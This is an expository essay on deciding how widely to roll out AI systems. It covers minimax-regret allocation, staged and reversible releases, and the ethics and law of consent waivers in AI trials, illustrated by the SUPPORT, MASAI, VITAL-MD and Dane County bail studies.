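Feit and Berman could estimate σ from thousands of earlier experiments. A deployer with a new kind of AI system may have no such record, so any probabilities it uses may be little more than guesses. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, the economist Charles Manski (2009) proposes a method that needs only the best and worst plausible results of the new option.

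Manski imagines a disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments. One works and the other doesn't, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone will live or everyone will die. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half are certain to survive. Manski thinks an agency could reasonably do either. But if a second group of people will fall ill later, the case for dividing is much stronger, because the agency will learn from the first group which treatment works and can then save everyone in the second.

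To decide how many people should get each option, Manski uses regret, the gap between the result a planner gets and the best result it could have had with full knowledge. Suppose the old option yields a, and the new one yields something between L and U, where L is below a and U is above it. If a share x of the population gets the new option, the worst possible regrets are:

if the new option is better: (1 − x) × (U − a)

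if the old option is better: x × (a − L)

Raising x makes the top figure smaller and the bottom one larger. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, which gives

x = (U − a)/(U − L)

This rule is called minimax regret. Suppose the old option's result is a = 70, and the new option's result could be anywhere from L = 60 to U = 90. The new option's share is then 20/30, or two thirds, and the worst regret is 6.7 points. Giving everyone the new option risks a regret of 10, and giving it to nobody risks 20. If the new option's worst result is −1,000 instead, its share falls to 20/1,090, which is under 2%, and the worst regret is 19.6, barely below the 20 risked by giving it to nobody. Dividing the population then gives almost no protection against error, and only the value of learning could justify it.

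*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) compares minimax regret with two more familiar rules. A planner who maximises expected value gives the new option to everyone if its expected result is above 70 and to nobody if it is below. This planner would test the option only to help people who come later, or because it is averse to risk. A strictly precautionary planner looks only at the worst case. Because the worst case of 60 is below 70, this planner gives the new option to nobody, and would do so even if the best case were 9,000. Minimax regret always divides the population when either option might turn out to be better.

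Manski's rule is weak because it depends entirely on the two bounds. Lowering L from 60 to −1,000 cuts the new option's share from 67% to 2%, even if every expert puts the chance of that disaster at one in a million. A deployer with good evidence about the probabilities should use that evidence. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, also accepts that large fixed costs can outweigh the benefits of using both options. A hospital that runs two workflows, for example, has to train and support staff for both. Manski's argument is better as a reason to avoid relying on a single option than as a guide to the exact share.

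The rule is more useful when a planner reapplies it as results arrive. In the 2009 paper, a school district is considering a summer programme for pupils about to enter high school. Without the programme, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four years of high school. The district at first knows only that the average with the programme must lie between 0 and 4, so under minimax regret it gives the programme to 32.5% of pupils. After a year, 90% of the pupils who received the programme have completed their first grade. Their average must now lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share given the programme rises to 40%. It then rises to 50%, 70% and 100% in the following years.

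Manski points out that each year's pupils get the best division that current knowledge supports, so nobody sacrifices anything for later pupils. This answers a common complaint against trials only for people who accept minimax regret as the standard. A parent who thinks the programme will probably help would still see a place in the control group as a loss.

### What the lottery itself costs

In the earlier example, the hospital group can train staff at only four clinics a month, so most clinics must wait with or without a lottery. The 40 clinics will wait a combined 180 months. If the assistant prevents an average of ten return visits per clinic per month, it could have prevented 1,800 return visits during that time. A different order would change which clinics wait, but not the total wait.

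A lottery does worse only if managers would have chosen a better order. Suppose the assistant prevents 12 visits a month at each of 20 clinics and 8 at each of the others. Managers who knew this would start with the 20 that benefit most, and 1,600 preventable visits would occur while clinics waited. A random order would lead to 1,800 on average, or 200 more. If the managers were wrong and started with the clinics that benefit least, 2,000 preventable visits would occur, 200 more than the lottery's average. If managers can't tell which clinics would benefit more, the lottery adds no visits on average.

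If the managers have good evidence about which clinics would benefit most, they can avoid even the 200 visits by putting those 20 clinics in the first half of the rollout and drawing lots within each half. The group can still compare clinics that have the assistant with similar clinics that don't. The remaining drawbacks are practical. Some clinics will get an inconvenient starting date, trainers may have to travel further, and someone has to collect the results.

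The calculation changes if the group could switch on the assistant at all 40 clinics on Monday. A ten-month rollout would then cause all 1,800 of those return visits if the assistant works, and the knowledge would have to be worth that many. But the group could make a comparison in two months by holding back 20 clinics, then decide whether to switch those on. That would cause 400 return visits if the assistant works. If the assistant turns out to cause return visits, any delay protects the patients who are waiting.

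### Releases that are hard to reverse

The group's results are useful only if the group can still act on them. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Greater uncertainty about future systems makes piloting and waiting more attractive but adds nothing to the value of deploying at once, since a company that has committed can't avoid the bad outcomes. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

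Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) examines the same question for a whole economy. In its model, each sector can adopt a new technology that makes output grow faster but may also lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous, so the best plan is to adopt it in a few sectors at first and speed up adoption later.

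In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear and leaves half of the adopting sectors stuck with the technology. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower when the technology adds more to growth because a more capable technology also does more damage. They chose these inputs to illustrate the model, so these timelines are not forecasts.

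Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports adopting a technology slowly, but it gives no reason to run trials. In the model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so early use adds no knowledge. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something, but leave experiments to future work.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people may discover some harms only by using the technology. Here is an example of how that changes the answer. Adopting AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 35% chance that AI also does damage of 3 in each period, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. On average, full adoption loses 0.05 in the first period. But it also reveals whether the damage is real, so if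 adoption is reversible, the planner can stop in the bad case and continue in the good one. The total expected value is positive:

−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.535

If the planner can't reverse adoption, full-scale adoption has an expected loss of about 0.1 over the two periods. The best plan in Gans's model is then to adopt at about 46% of full scale and expand only if no harm appears. Without any chance to learn, the planner shouldn't adopt at all. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests reveal the harm without any public use. Where that works, the planner has no reason to release a system early just to learn about it.

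Gans is right that delay alone doesn't answer questions about how people behave with a system. But he argues for speed by assuming that the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to the number of users. A small fraction of users is enough to detect many harms, as the 0.5% in the table of test sizes shows. A universal launch can also make a harm harder to detect, because it leaves no control group.

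Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that a limited number of users can be enough to reveal a system's risks. They find limited releases valuable when uncertainty is high and the developer can still withdraw the system. Because developers may be too optimistic about harm to others, the economists would let a regulator require a limited release and then decide whether to allow a wider one. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer limiting access to learn about risks. A restricted release can reveal serious problems even if users aren't chosen at random, but it is a poor way to measure an average effect if those users differ from everyone else.

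Some side effects take years to appear, however many people are exposed. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that its developer can scale up but not down. People learn about its effects both from wider use and from the passage of time. The developer may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a limit on scale, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the developer privately knows. The hospital group could apply the same idea by allowing only ten clinics to use the assistant until it has three months of results. The limit would reduce the harm from a mistake, and choosing the ten clinics by lot would make a mistake easier to detect.

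### When a lottery is the wrong tool

If the group already knows that the assistant often recommends dangerous doses, a trial has almost no value, because no plausible result would justify releasing the assistant with that fault. The vendor should fix it first. A trial of the corrected version may then be worthwhile, since nobody will yet know whether the correction works in a busy clinic.

Irreversible harm needs more care. Medical trials accept some risk of death, but stopping one protects everyone who hasn't yet had the treatment. Some harms from software continue after the deployer switches it off. If the assistant leaks patients' records, the group can't recall the copies, and a small first stage doesn't help the people whose records are already public. The group should therefore test for leaks with invented records before connecting the assistant to real ones.

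A randomized rollout can't work for an open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify the model. Anyone who downloads it can pass it on to people outside the chosen group, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. The developer could first offer the model on its own servers to randomly chosen users. That would show how the model affects ordinary users, but not what someone could do with it after removing its safeguards, so the developer has to investigate that separately before publishing the parameters.

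Catastrophic risks undermine the comparison between people with and without access to a model. If the model helped someone start a pandemic, people without access would fall ill too, so the two groups might show no difference despite the disaster. Manski recognises a similar limit in climate policy. A government could vary carbon emissions rules between firms, but every firm's emissions affect the whole planet.

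This also changes the result of Manski's formula. With a worst case of −1,000, the formula assigned just under 2% of people to the new option, but that assumes that 2% of users cause 2% of the harm. If a single user could cause all of it, giving the model to anyone risks a regret of 1,070, while giving it to nobody risks only 20, so the right share is zero. An uneventful trial would provide little reassurance, because a sample large enough to measure ordinary benefits can easily miss a very rare harm.

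Developers have to look for such dangers before release, for example by paying experts to try to misuse the model under secure conditions. Researchers can still use random assignment at this stage, giving some volunteers access to the model and others only ordinary reference material, then comparing how well the two groups do on harmless tasks that require similar skills. If the volunteers with the model do much better, the developer is warned before anyone outside the laboratory has access to it.

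## When a trial may go ahead without individual consent

A trial of the assistant in the hospital group's 40 clinics would include patients who came for treatment rather than to take part in research. Researchers normally have to explain a study to each person and enrol only those who agree, as in the Kenyan trial of an AI assistant, where they obtained written consent. But an ethics committee can grant a waiver of consent, which lets researchers enrol people without asking each of them first. Whether the committee should grant one depends mostly on how much risk the trial adds and how asking everyone would affect the results.

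### What asking does to the results

People who sign consent forms tend to differ from people who don't. Suppose the assistant prevents 20 return visits per 1,000 patients among those who would sign, perhaps because they describe their symptoms fully, and none among everyone else. If 40% sign, the trial will show a benefit of 20 per 1,000, but using the assistant for everyone will prevent only 8 per 1,000.

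For *Does Waiver of Informed Consent in Low-Risk Randomised Controlled Trials Improve Research Inclusion?* (2026), Watson, Alexander and colleagues searched a UK register for trials outside emergency care that randomized individual patients without first asking their consent. They found nine, all testing ways to get more people to have cancer screening, such as text-message reminders and a bowel-cancer test kit adapted for South Asian patients in Bradford. They estimate that in populations this large, perhaps 5% to 15% of the people approached would consent. The trials needed to reach people who ignore screening invitations, and those people would probably ignore a study invitation too. Asking for consent would also have interfered with the treatment, because telling people about a study of screening reminders would remind them about screening.

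Cluster randomization causes a different problem, because a patient may be unable to refuse what her clinic is assigned. If a lottery gives the clinic a new booking system, a patient who objects can keep her records out of the analysis, but she has to use the system or go elsewhere. She can refuse an AI assistant more easily, because the doctor can close it for one appointment. That refusal is imperfect, since doctors carry over what they learn from using the assistant at other appointments, but the hospital group couldn't honestly tell an ethics committee that its patients have nothing to refuse.

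### The American criteria

US research rules allow a committee to waive consent, or to leave out parts of the usual consent process, if a study meets five criteria. They appear in section 46.116(f) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, write that pragmatic trials frequently satisfy them:

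1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the participants.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information or biological samples, researchers could not practicably carry it out with material that hides people's identities.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, researchers will give participants additional relevant information afterwards.

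For decades these criteria didn't cover trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, such as those of drugs and medical devices. The agency allowed exceptions to consent only in certain life-threatening emergencies and military operations. In 2016 Congress gave it the power to allow more, and in 2017 it told researchers that it would not object to waivers for minimal-risk studies. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent for Minimal Risk Clinical Investigations* (2023) made the change formal and adopted the same five criteria, effective January 2024. This rule matters for AI because some diagnostic software counts as a medical device.

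Research officially poses "minimal risk" if the likelihood and size of the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate are no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. Members of the public told the FDA that this definition was vague. One commenter asked whose daily life was the standard, since researchers could exploit people who live somewhere dangerous. The agency kept the wording, arguing that committees have used it since 1991, but added that a study using an invasive procedure for research purposes would generally not qualify.

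The definition of minimal risk is hardest to apply to patients whose ordinary care is already risky. Someone in intensive care may face a 20% chance of death whether or not she joins a study. If a committee counts that whole risk, no trial in intensive care can be minimal-risk, but many can be if it counts only the risk that the study adds. The definition refers to harm "anticipated in the research", which favours counting only the added risk, but a committee then has to work out what would have happened without the study.

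The Korean trial *VITAL-MD* shows how researchers usually argue for waiving individual consent. It tests an AI system that predicts cardiac arrest on the general wards of four hospitals. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, gives three reasons for a waiver: the warnings add to standard care and doctors are free to ignore them, no patient loses access to standard care, and asking every inpatient for consent would be infeasible and could bias the sample. The committees at all four hospitals agreed to the waiver.

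A trial of a system that could save lives can still carry minimal risk, because a chance of benefit isn't a risk, and patients on wards still waiting for the system get the care they would have had anyway. The committee reviewing the trial should focus on what could go wrong where the system is running. For example, false alarms might pull nurses away from sicker patients, or a doctor who would otherwise have looked again might be reassured by the lack of an alert. Letting staff ignore warnings does little to prevent either problem.

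People disagree about what "practicably" means as much as they do about "minimal risk". One comment to the FDA complained that some committees waive consent only when a study would be impossible with it, while others waive it because the investigator would rather not ask. The FDA rejects both readings. A study can qualify for a waiver if requiring consent would bias the results, raise ethical problems of its own, or cause a delay long enough to be a scientific or ethical concern. The agency also agrees with a federal advisory committee that convenience, cost and speed aren't enough by themselves to justify a waiver. If researchers can do sound research using only people who consent, the FDA thinks they should.

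For the 40 clinics, the hospital group should estimate how many patients would consent, how they would differ from the rest, and whether adjusting for patients' known characteristics would correct for the difference. Pointing out that it has a lot of patients is not enough. A pilot in two clinics could answer much of this before the committee meets.

People disagree most about the requirement to protect rights and welfare. Some hold that everyone has a right to decide whether to be in research, and that every waiver violates it. The FDA replies that researchers can also respect people by keeping risk low, having the study independently reviewed and informing them afterwards. That reply is reasonable only if most patients would accept it. One commenter cited research suggesting that many people would refuse to join studies that enrol them without consent, and proposed that researchers first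 establish that an appropriate majority would agree. The FDA declined because it thought the requirement too burdensome, and because people's decisions depend on things like how researchers recruit them and whether they trust the hospital. It does let committees consider whether the population would be likely to object. The hospital group should survey a few hundred patients, which is a small burden for a rollout that will reach tens of thousands.

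### Who is a participant when clinics are randomized?

*The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (2012), the main international guidance on cluster trials, requires individual consent by default. An ethics committee may waive consent if the study isn't feasible otherwise and both the intervention and the data collection pose no more than minimal risk. When researchers can't identify patients before randomization, they should seek consent as soon as they can, and before the patients receive the intervention or provide data.

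Under the Ottawa Statement, a clinic director can give permission for the clinic to take part, and researchers should get that permission when the trial affects the organisation's interests. But the director can't consent on behalf of the patients. Likewise, the hospital group's decision to buy the assistant isn't its patients' agreement to a trial.

Researchers have to decide who is a participant before they can decide whose consent to seek. Under the Ottawa Statement, people count if they are meant to receive the intervention, if researchers deliberately alter their surroundings, or if researchers interact with them or obtain their identifiable private information to collect data about them. Doctors are therefore participants in a trial of an assistant that advises them, and researchers need consent or a waiver for them too. The patients may count only because someone studies their records.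 *The ethics of cluster randomized trials requires further evaluation* criticises this approach, arguing that patients can also be research subjects when an intervention affects them indirectly. The criticism is strong for AI advice, because a patient who never interacts with the assistant still bears the consequences if her doctor stops a drug on its advice.

Researchers often leave these questions unanswered in their published reports. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reviewed stepped-wedge trials, the design that UW Health used for its scribe, and found that reports rarely covered consent from health workers. Of the reports that covered patient consent, almost half stated that the researchers had either not obtained it or received a waiver, and many gave no clear reason. The Ottawa Statement's 15 recommendations are now 14 years old, and *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical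 Design and Conduct* identifies newer developments in trial design that need guidance. An update was still forthcoming in January 2026.

### Between a signature and silence

A committee can choose brief spoken consent as a middle option between a ten-page form and telling patients nothing. In *Informed Consent for Pragmatic Trials* (2014), Scott Kim and Franklin Miller proposed this for trials that compare accepted treatments. During the appointment, the doctor describes both treatments, explains that nobody knows which is better and that chance will decide which one the patient gets, asks whether the patient agrees, and records the answer. This takes a few minutes and lets patients refuse before they are assigned a treatment, although they may find it hard to say no to their own doctor.

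Researchers can also notify people about a study and include everyone who doesn't opt out. This usually keeps far more people in than asking for signatures, but it gives people a real choice only if the notice reaches them and they understand it. In the largest of Watson's nine trials, a lung-screening study in Yorkshire, the researchers excluded 0.14% of 89,917 people because they had registered an objection, either to the study or to research use of their health records in general. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that most people support the approach or at least don't oppose it, but they caution that patients may not have understood how to object. The researchers randomized people before seeking consent and fully explained the study only to those who came for a lung check. People who have never heard of a study can't object to it, so the low figure is weak evidence of what the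 control group would have wanted.

Telling patients about a trial is worthwhile even when they can't opt out. O'Rourke and colleagues think researchers should inform participants by default, because many people want to know when they are in a study and because a committee judges risk for patients in general. A particular patient may have a concern the committee never considered, and she can raise it only if she knows about the trial. Researchers can inform patients through letters, posters, emails or a brief word from the doctor. O'Rourke and colleagues also think that denying patients an opt-out requires a compelling reason, and that the case for offering one grows as the study departs from standard care.

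To notify patients about the assistant, the hospital group could add a paragraph to each appointment message. It would explain that some clinics are using new software, that chance decides which clinics get it first, what the software does, and how to have the doctor switch it off. A clause in the terms of service of the group's patient website would not count as notice, because almost nobody would read it. The group would also have to train receptionists and doctors to handle requests. If switching the assistant off takes a doctor five minutes, patients will not be able to opt out in practice.

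### Does drawing lots add risk?

All these lighter forms of consent assume that random assignment is itself nearly harmless. The longest dispute about that assumption concerns SUPPORT, a US trial of oxygen levels in very premature babies. Too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes, and too little can injure the brain or kill. Doctors at the time generally kept oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin carrying oxygen, between 85% and 95%. Between 2005 and 2009, the researchers randomly assigned 1,316 babies to a lower range, 85% to 89%, or a higher one, 91% to 95%. They adjusted the monitors to show slightly false readings so that staff wouldn't know which range a baby was assigned to.

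*Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (2010) reported the results:

| | Lower target | Higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Died before leaving hospital | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Severe eye disease, among survivors | 8.6% | 17.9% |

The parents had signed consent forms, so the dispute was about what the forms left out. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal office that enforces the research rules, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham that its form did not describe the foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. The form stated that parents should expect no added risk because every treatment in the study was standard care. Similar trials could often qualify for a waiver of consent if that reassurance was sound, but would need full consent if it was false.

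The leaders of NIH, which funded the trial, defended it in *In Support of SUPPORT* (Hudson, Guttmacher and Collins, 2013). They argued that both oxygen targets lay within the range doctors already used, that the researchers had no good reason to expect more deaths at the lower one, and that a baby outside the trial would also have had a target that nobody could show was best. Defenders added that babies in both groups survived more often than eligible babies who were not enrolled. That comparison is weak because the researchers usually had to get consent before the birth, and the mothers who gave it had received better care in pregnancy. The trial therefore had the same problem of unrepresentative volunteers that leads other researchers to seek waivers.

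Ruth Macklin, Lois Shepherd and colleagues objected in *The OHRP and SUPPORT: Another View* (2013) that the trial changed the babies' care. Outside the trial, doctors could aim for the middle of the range or adjust the oxygen as a baby's condition changed, but babies in the trial were randomly assigned to one end, and the altered monitors made individual adjustment harder. The researchers had also chosen death as one of the outcomes to measure, which suggested to critics that they could foresee a difference. Defenders answered that the researchers had to count deaths because a baby who dies can't later develop eye disease.

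Some arithmetic shows where the two sides really differ. Let q be the share of babies who would have had the higher target in ordinary care. The trial gives it to half of them, so

added risk of death = (q − 1/2) × (19.9% − 16.2%)

If ordinary care was split evenly between the trial's two targets, the trial added no risk on average. If three quarters of babies would otherwise have had the higher target, the trial raised the risk of death by about 0.9 percentage points and reduced severe eye disease among survivors by about 2.3 points. Both estimates assume that ordinary care was a mixture of the two targets, and part of the critics' objection was that it wasn't.

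But the death rates in the formula come from the trial itself. Before it began, someone with no idea which target was safer would have expected a difference of zero, so the added risk would have been zero for any value of q. This is the defenders' best argument, and equipoise supports it, but it concerns only the overall expectation. Parents might care more about a small chance of death than a larger chance of blindness, or the reverse, and a doctor could have taken that into account. Askie and colleagues (2018) later confirmed that parents had been facing this trade-off in *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability in Extremely Preterm Infants*. They pooled data on nearly 5,000 babies from five trials and found more deaths with the lower target and more treatment for eye disease with the higher one.

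The federal office suspended its action against the university in 2013, but in its 2014 draft guidance it nevertheless sided with the critics on disclosure. It said researchers should tell participants about a serious risk if the trial is designed to measure whether two standard treatments differ in that risk, and if joining would change which treatment some people get. This is the right rule for SUPPORT, because the babies' lives and sight were at stake, and the researchers were already talking to the parents and could easily have added a sentence about the risk of death.

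Choosing between accepted options by lottery adds little risk when ordinary care already varies for reasons unrelated to the patient, doctors remain free to depart from the assignment, and few patients would have a reason to prefer one option. A comparison of two brands of hospital soap probably meets all these conditions. The AI assistant meets some of them. Doctors can overrule it, but it isn't yet an accepted treatment, and some patients have firm views about AI.

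### Sweden's breast screening trial

Sweden invites women for regular breast X-rays, and two radiologists normally read each examination. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of this work. Its software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring examinations. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

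*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports a trial for which Sweden's ethics authority waived written consent. The screening invitation and text-message reminders mentioned the trial and linked to a website with details in Swedish and English. Women could decline at their appointment and get the standard reading. The hospital's image system randomized everyone else after the X-ray, so neither the woman nor the person taking the images knew her group.

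The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported this rate for 105,934 randomized women. The figures for workload and cancers found at screening come from the earlier safety analysis of about 80,000 women.

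| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings than the control group, and its rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times as high (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, but it rules out an increase of more than 20%, the most the researchers had decided beforehand to accept.

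Sweden doesn't apply the American criteria, but they are a useful test of the arrangement. Minimal risk is the hardest to judge, because about nine in ten women in the AI group had one radiologist read their scans instead of two. An analysis that Lång's team cite found that a second reader catches 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. If the software had been useless and every woman had lost her second reader, roughly one in 2,300 would have had a cancer missed as a result. The real risk looked much smaller, because in earlier studies of the same software on old images, 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening had found were in the highest-scoring tenth, the group that kept two readers in the trial. If the extra cancers that second readers catch followed the same pattern, the risk would fall to about one in 20,000, although those may be the faint cancers that software also scores low.

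The researchers also planned a safety check partway through, with a minimum acceptable rate of cancer detection. A committee could reasonably call the remaining risk minimal, but only because of those earlier studies. A missed cancer can be fatal, so a hunch that the software works would not have been enough.

A waiver would have been harder to justify under the "practicably" requirement, because Norway is testing the same software and asking every woman to sign a consent form. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a first trial that began recruiting in November 2024, with the goal of reaching about 140,000 women during 2026. Women read in the consent text that the program may miss signs of cancer or cause false alarms, and that they can withdraw later without giving a reason. MASAI took about 20 months to enrol its participants, so asking for signed consent doesn't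 appear to cause an extreme delay.

This is good evidence that researchers can ask for consent. It doesn't show that the women who sign will represent those who attend screening, and if many decline, the researchers may learn less about women who are wary of research or can't read the form. An American committee would still have to explain why Swedish researchers couldn't ask for consent when Norwegian researchers are doing so. On the FDA's reading of the word, MASAI's claim to a waiver is doubtful unless its researchers could show that requiring signatures would have distorted the sample.

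The trial would have met the criterion on identifiable information fairly easily. To count interval cancers, the researchers had to match each woman's images with her later cancer diagnoses, which required some way of identifying her. Their treatment of rights and welfare also looks sound. Women learned about the trial before they came, could refuse and still be screened, and could withdraw later and have their data removed. That protection depends on women having read the letter, and a survey at the screening sites could have checked whether they had.

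Because the women had notice beforehand, the researchers had less to tell them afterwards. But a woman whose cancer appears a year after a clear result may want to know whether one radiologist or two looked at her images. The researchers should be ready to tell her, because she can't learn this from the published average.

TrialX's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the registry entry for the American trial of AI in breast screening. Six regional health systems plan to randomize 400,000 examinations to a radiologist with an AI tool or a radiologist alone, which is the usual care there. It is easier to argue that the risk is minimal here than in Sweden, because the tool adds to usual care without removing a reader, but it could still mislead the radiologist. The trial excludes only patients who have opted out of all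 research at their health system, so a patient who objects only to AI would have to refuse all other research there too.

### Defendants and the judge's score

A defendant can't assume that a judge wants the same outcome they do, as a patient usually can with a doctor. In Dane County, Wisconsin, James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that judges in many American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It uses a person's age and criminal record to estimate the chance that they will miss a court date or be arrested again, and it flags a raised risk of violence.

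The researchers had the score calculated in every case but used odd and even case numbers to decide whether the judge saw it. The judge then chose between release on a signed promise and cash bail, which keeps people in jail if they can't pay. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Overall, seeing the score made little difference to judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour. There were hints that it made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky. It had little effect on racial differences.

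A further analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), found that the score's recommendations didn't make judges more accurate in deciding who needed cash bail, and that following the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the score, helped pay for the research, though the results were probably unwelcome to it.

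Courts don't ask defendants for consent before using such a score, which is the first argument for not asking them about the trial. The county could lawfully have given the score to judges in every case or in none. The judge kept full authority over each decision, and the score drew on records that a judge may consult anyway. Consent would also have meant little, because a person who has just spent a night in a cell may fear that refusing will annoy the judge. Defendants with clean records would have had the most reason to agree, so a trial limited to those who consented would have left out many of the people the score might harm.

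These are strong reasons to think that signed consent wouldn't have protected defendants, but they don't show that the risk was minimal. A few extra days in jail can make someone lose a job or a home, which is not a risk of ordinary life. US rules for research funded by the federal health department treat people detained before trial as prisoners. Those rules judge minimal risk against the daily lives of healthy people, so the hardship of life in custody can't raise the limit. Defenders of the trial can reply, much as SUPPORT's defenders did, that nobody knew whether using the score would put more people in jail or fewer. As with the babies, that answers a complaint about average risk but not one about what happened to a particular person.

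In *The Manhattan Bail Project* (1963), Ares, Rankin and Sturz described an earlier trial in which staff interviewed people under arrest in New York and identified those with strong ties to the community. The staff recommended to the judge that a random half of these people be released without bail, and withheld the same recommendation for the other half. Judges released about 60% of the first group and about 15% of the second. The people in the control group were no worse off than if the project had never existed, and the result helped change American bail law. But the staff had information that would probably have freed many people in the control group.

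Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System*, tested hospital software that warned doctors about prescription problems such as dangerous drug combinations. It generated warnings for all 6,480 patients but showed them to doctors for only half. The ethics committee waived signed consent because the research involved only standard medical practice. That reason doesn't account for the warnings that the software generated but nobody saw. The software changed practice for only about four patients in 100, so hiding the warnings probably did little harm, but the committee couldn't have known that in advance.

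A deployer that withholds a prediction it has already made should therefore meet a higher standard than one that simply hasn't installed the system yet. It can have the software release any warning so serious that no reasonable doctor would want to miss it, and compare only the rest. Courts have a safeguard that hospitals lack, because defendants have lawyers. A court that runs such a trial should tell defence lawyers how it works, and let them see the score and ask for a new bail hearing soon after the first decision. Some defendants would then leave jail earlier than planned, but the researchers could still measure the judge's first decision, and nobody would stay in jail for weeks just to preserve the comparison.

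## Companies that test on their own users

The Swedish and Korean trials needed permission from an ethics authority to enrol patients without signed consent. A software company can usually run an A/B test without permission from anyone outside the company. It can immediately change a product for half of its users, measure what they do and never tell them.

### Which tests American research law reaches

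US federal rules on research with people apply mainly in two situations. The Common Rule, a regulation shared by most federal departments, covers research that those departments conduct or fund. The FDA's rules cover clinical studies of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. Neither set of rules usually applies when a company spends its own money to test a shopping site, a social network or a chatbot. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, extends the federal protections to privately funded research.

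Federal money alone doesn't bring a test under the Common Rule either. The test must also be designed to produce generalizable knowledge, and a shop that compares two checkout pages may only want to know which one increases its own sales.

These boundaries have little to do with risk. If a university team uses a federal grant to give 500 lonely adults one of two AI companions and see which group feels better, it has to take its plan to an ethics committee. The company that makes the companions can run the same comparison on five million customers without asking one.

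Partnerships between companies and universities can also escape ethics review. Cornell's institutional review board (IRB) decided that the Facebook emotional contagion study didn't need its review, because Facebook had collected the data and Cornell's researcher saw only the results. The law professor James Grimmelmann uses the term "IRB laundering" for academics who sidestep ethics review by working with a company.

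If the FDA treats the assistant in the 40 clinics as a medical device, federal rules cover the vendor's clinical studies even if they receive no public money. Those rules usually don't cover a general chatbot, even when the same patients ask it about the same symptoms.

### Europe's rules for testing high-risk AI

The European Union starts from what a system does rather than from who pays for the study. Its AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, policing, migration and the courts, which the Act lists in its Annex III, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* reproduces the conditions for trying such a system on real people before its launch. They bind the provider, meaning the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, whether it tests alone or together with a deployer.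 The main ones are:

- The provider submits a testing plan to a national authority, which must approve it. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The provider registers the test in an EU database.
- The test lasts no more than six months. The provider can add another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
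- The people in the test give informed consent.
- Qualified staff oversee the test, and they can effectively reverse or disregard whatever the system recommends.
- The provider reports serious incidents, and it suspends or ends the test if it can't reduce the danger at once.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* sets out what consent involves. Before the test, the provider has to explain its purpose, how long each person will take part, what inconvenience it may cause and how to have the system's decision reversed. It must date and document each person's consent and give them a copy. People can refuse, or leave later without giving a reason or losing anything by it, and can ask the provider to delete their data for good.

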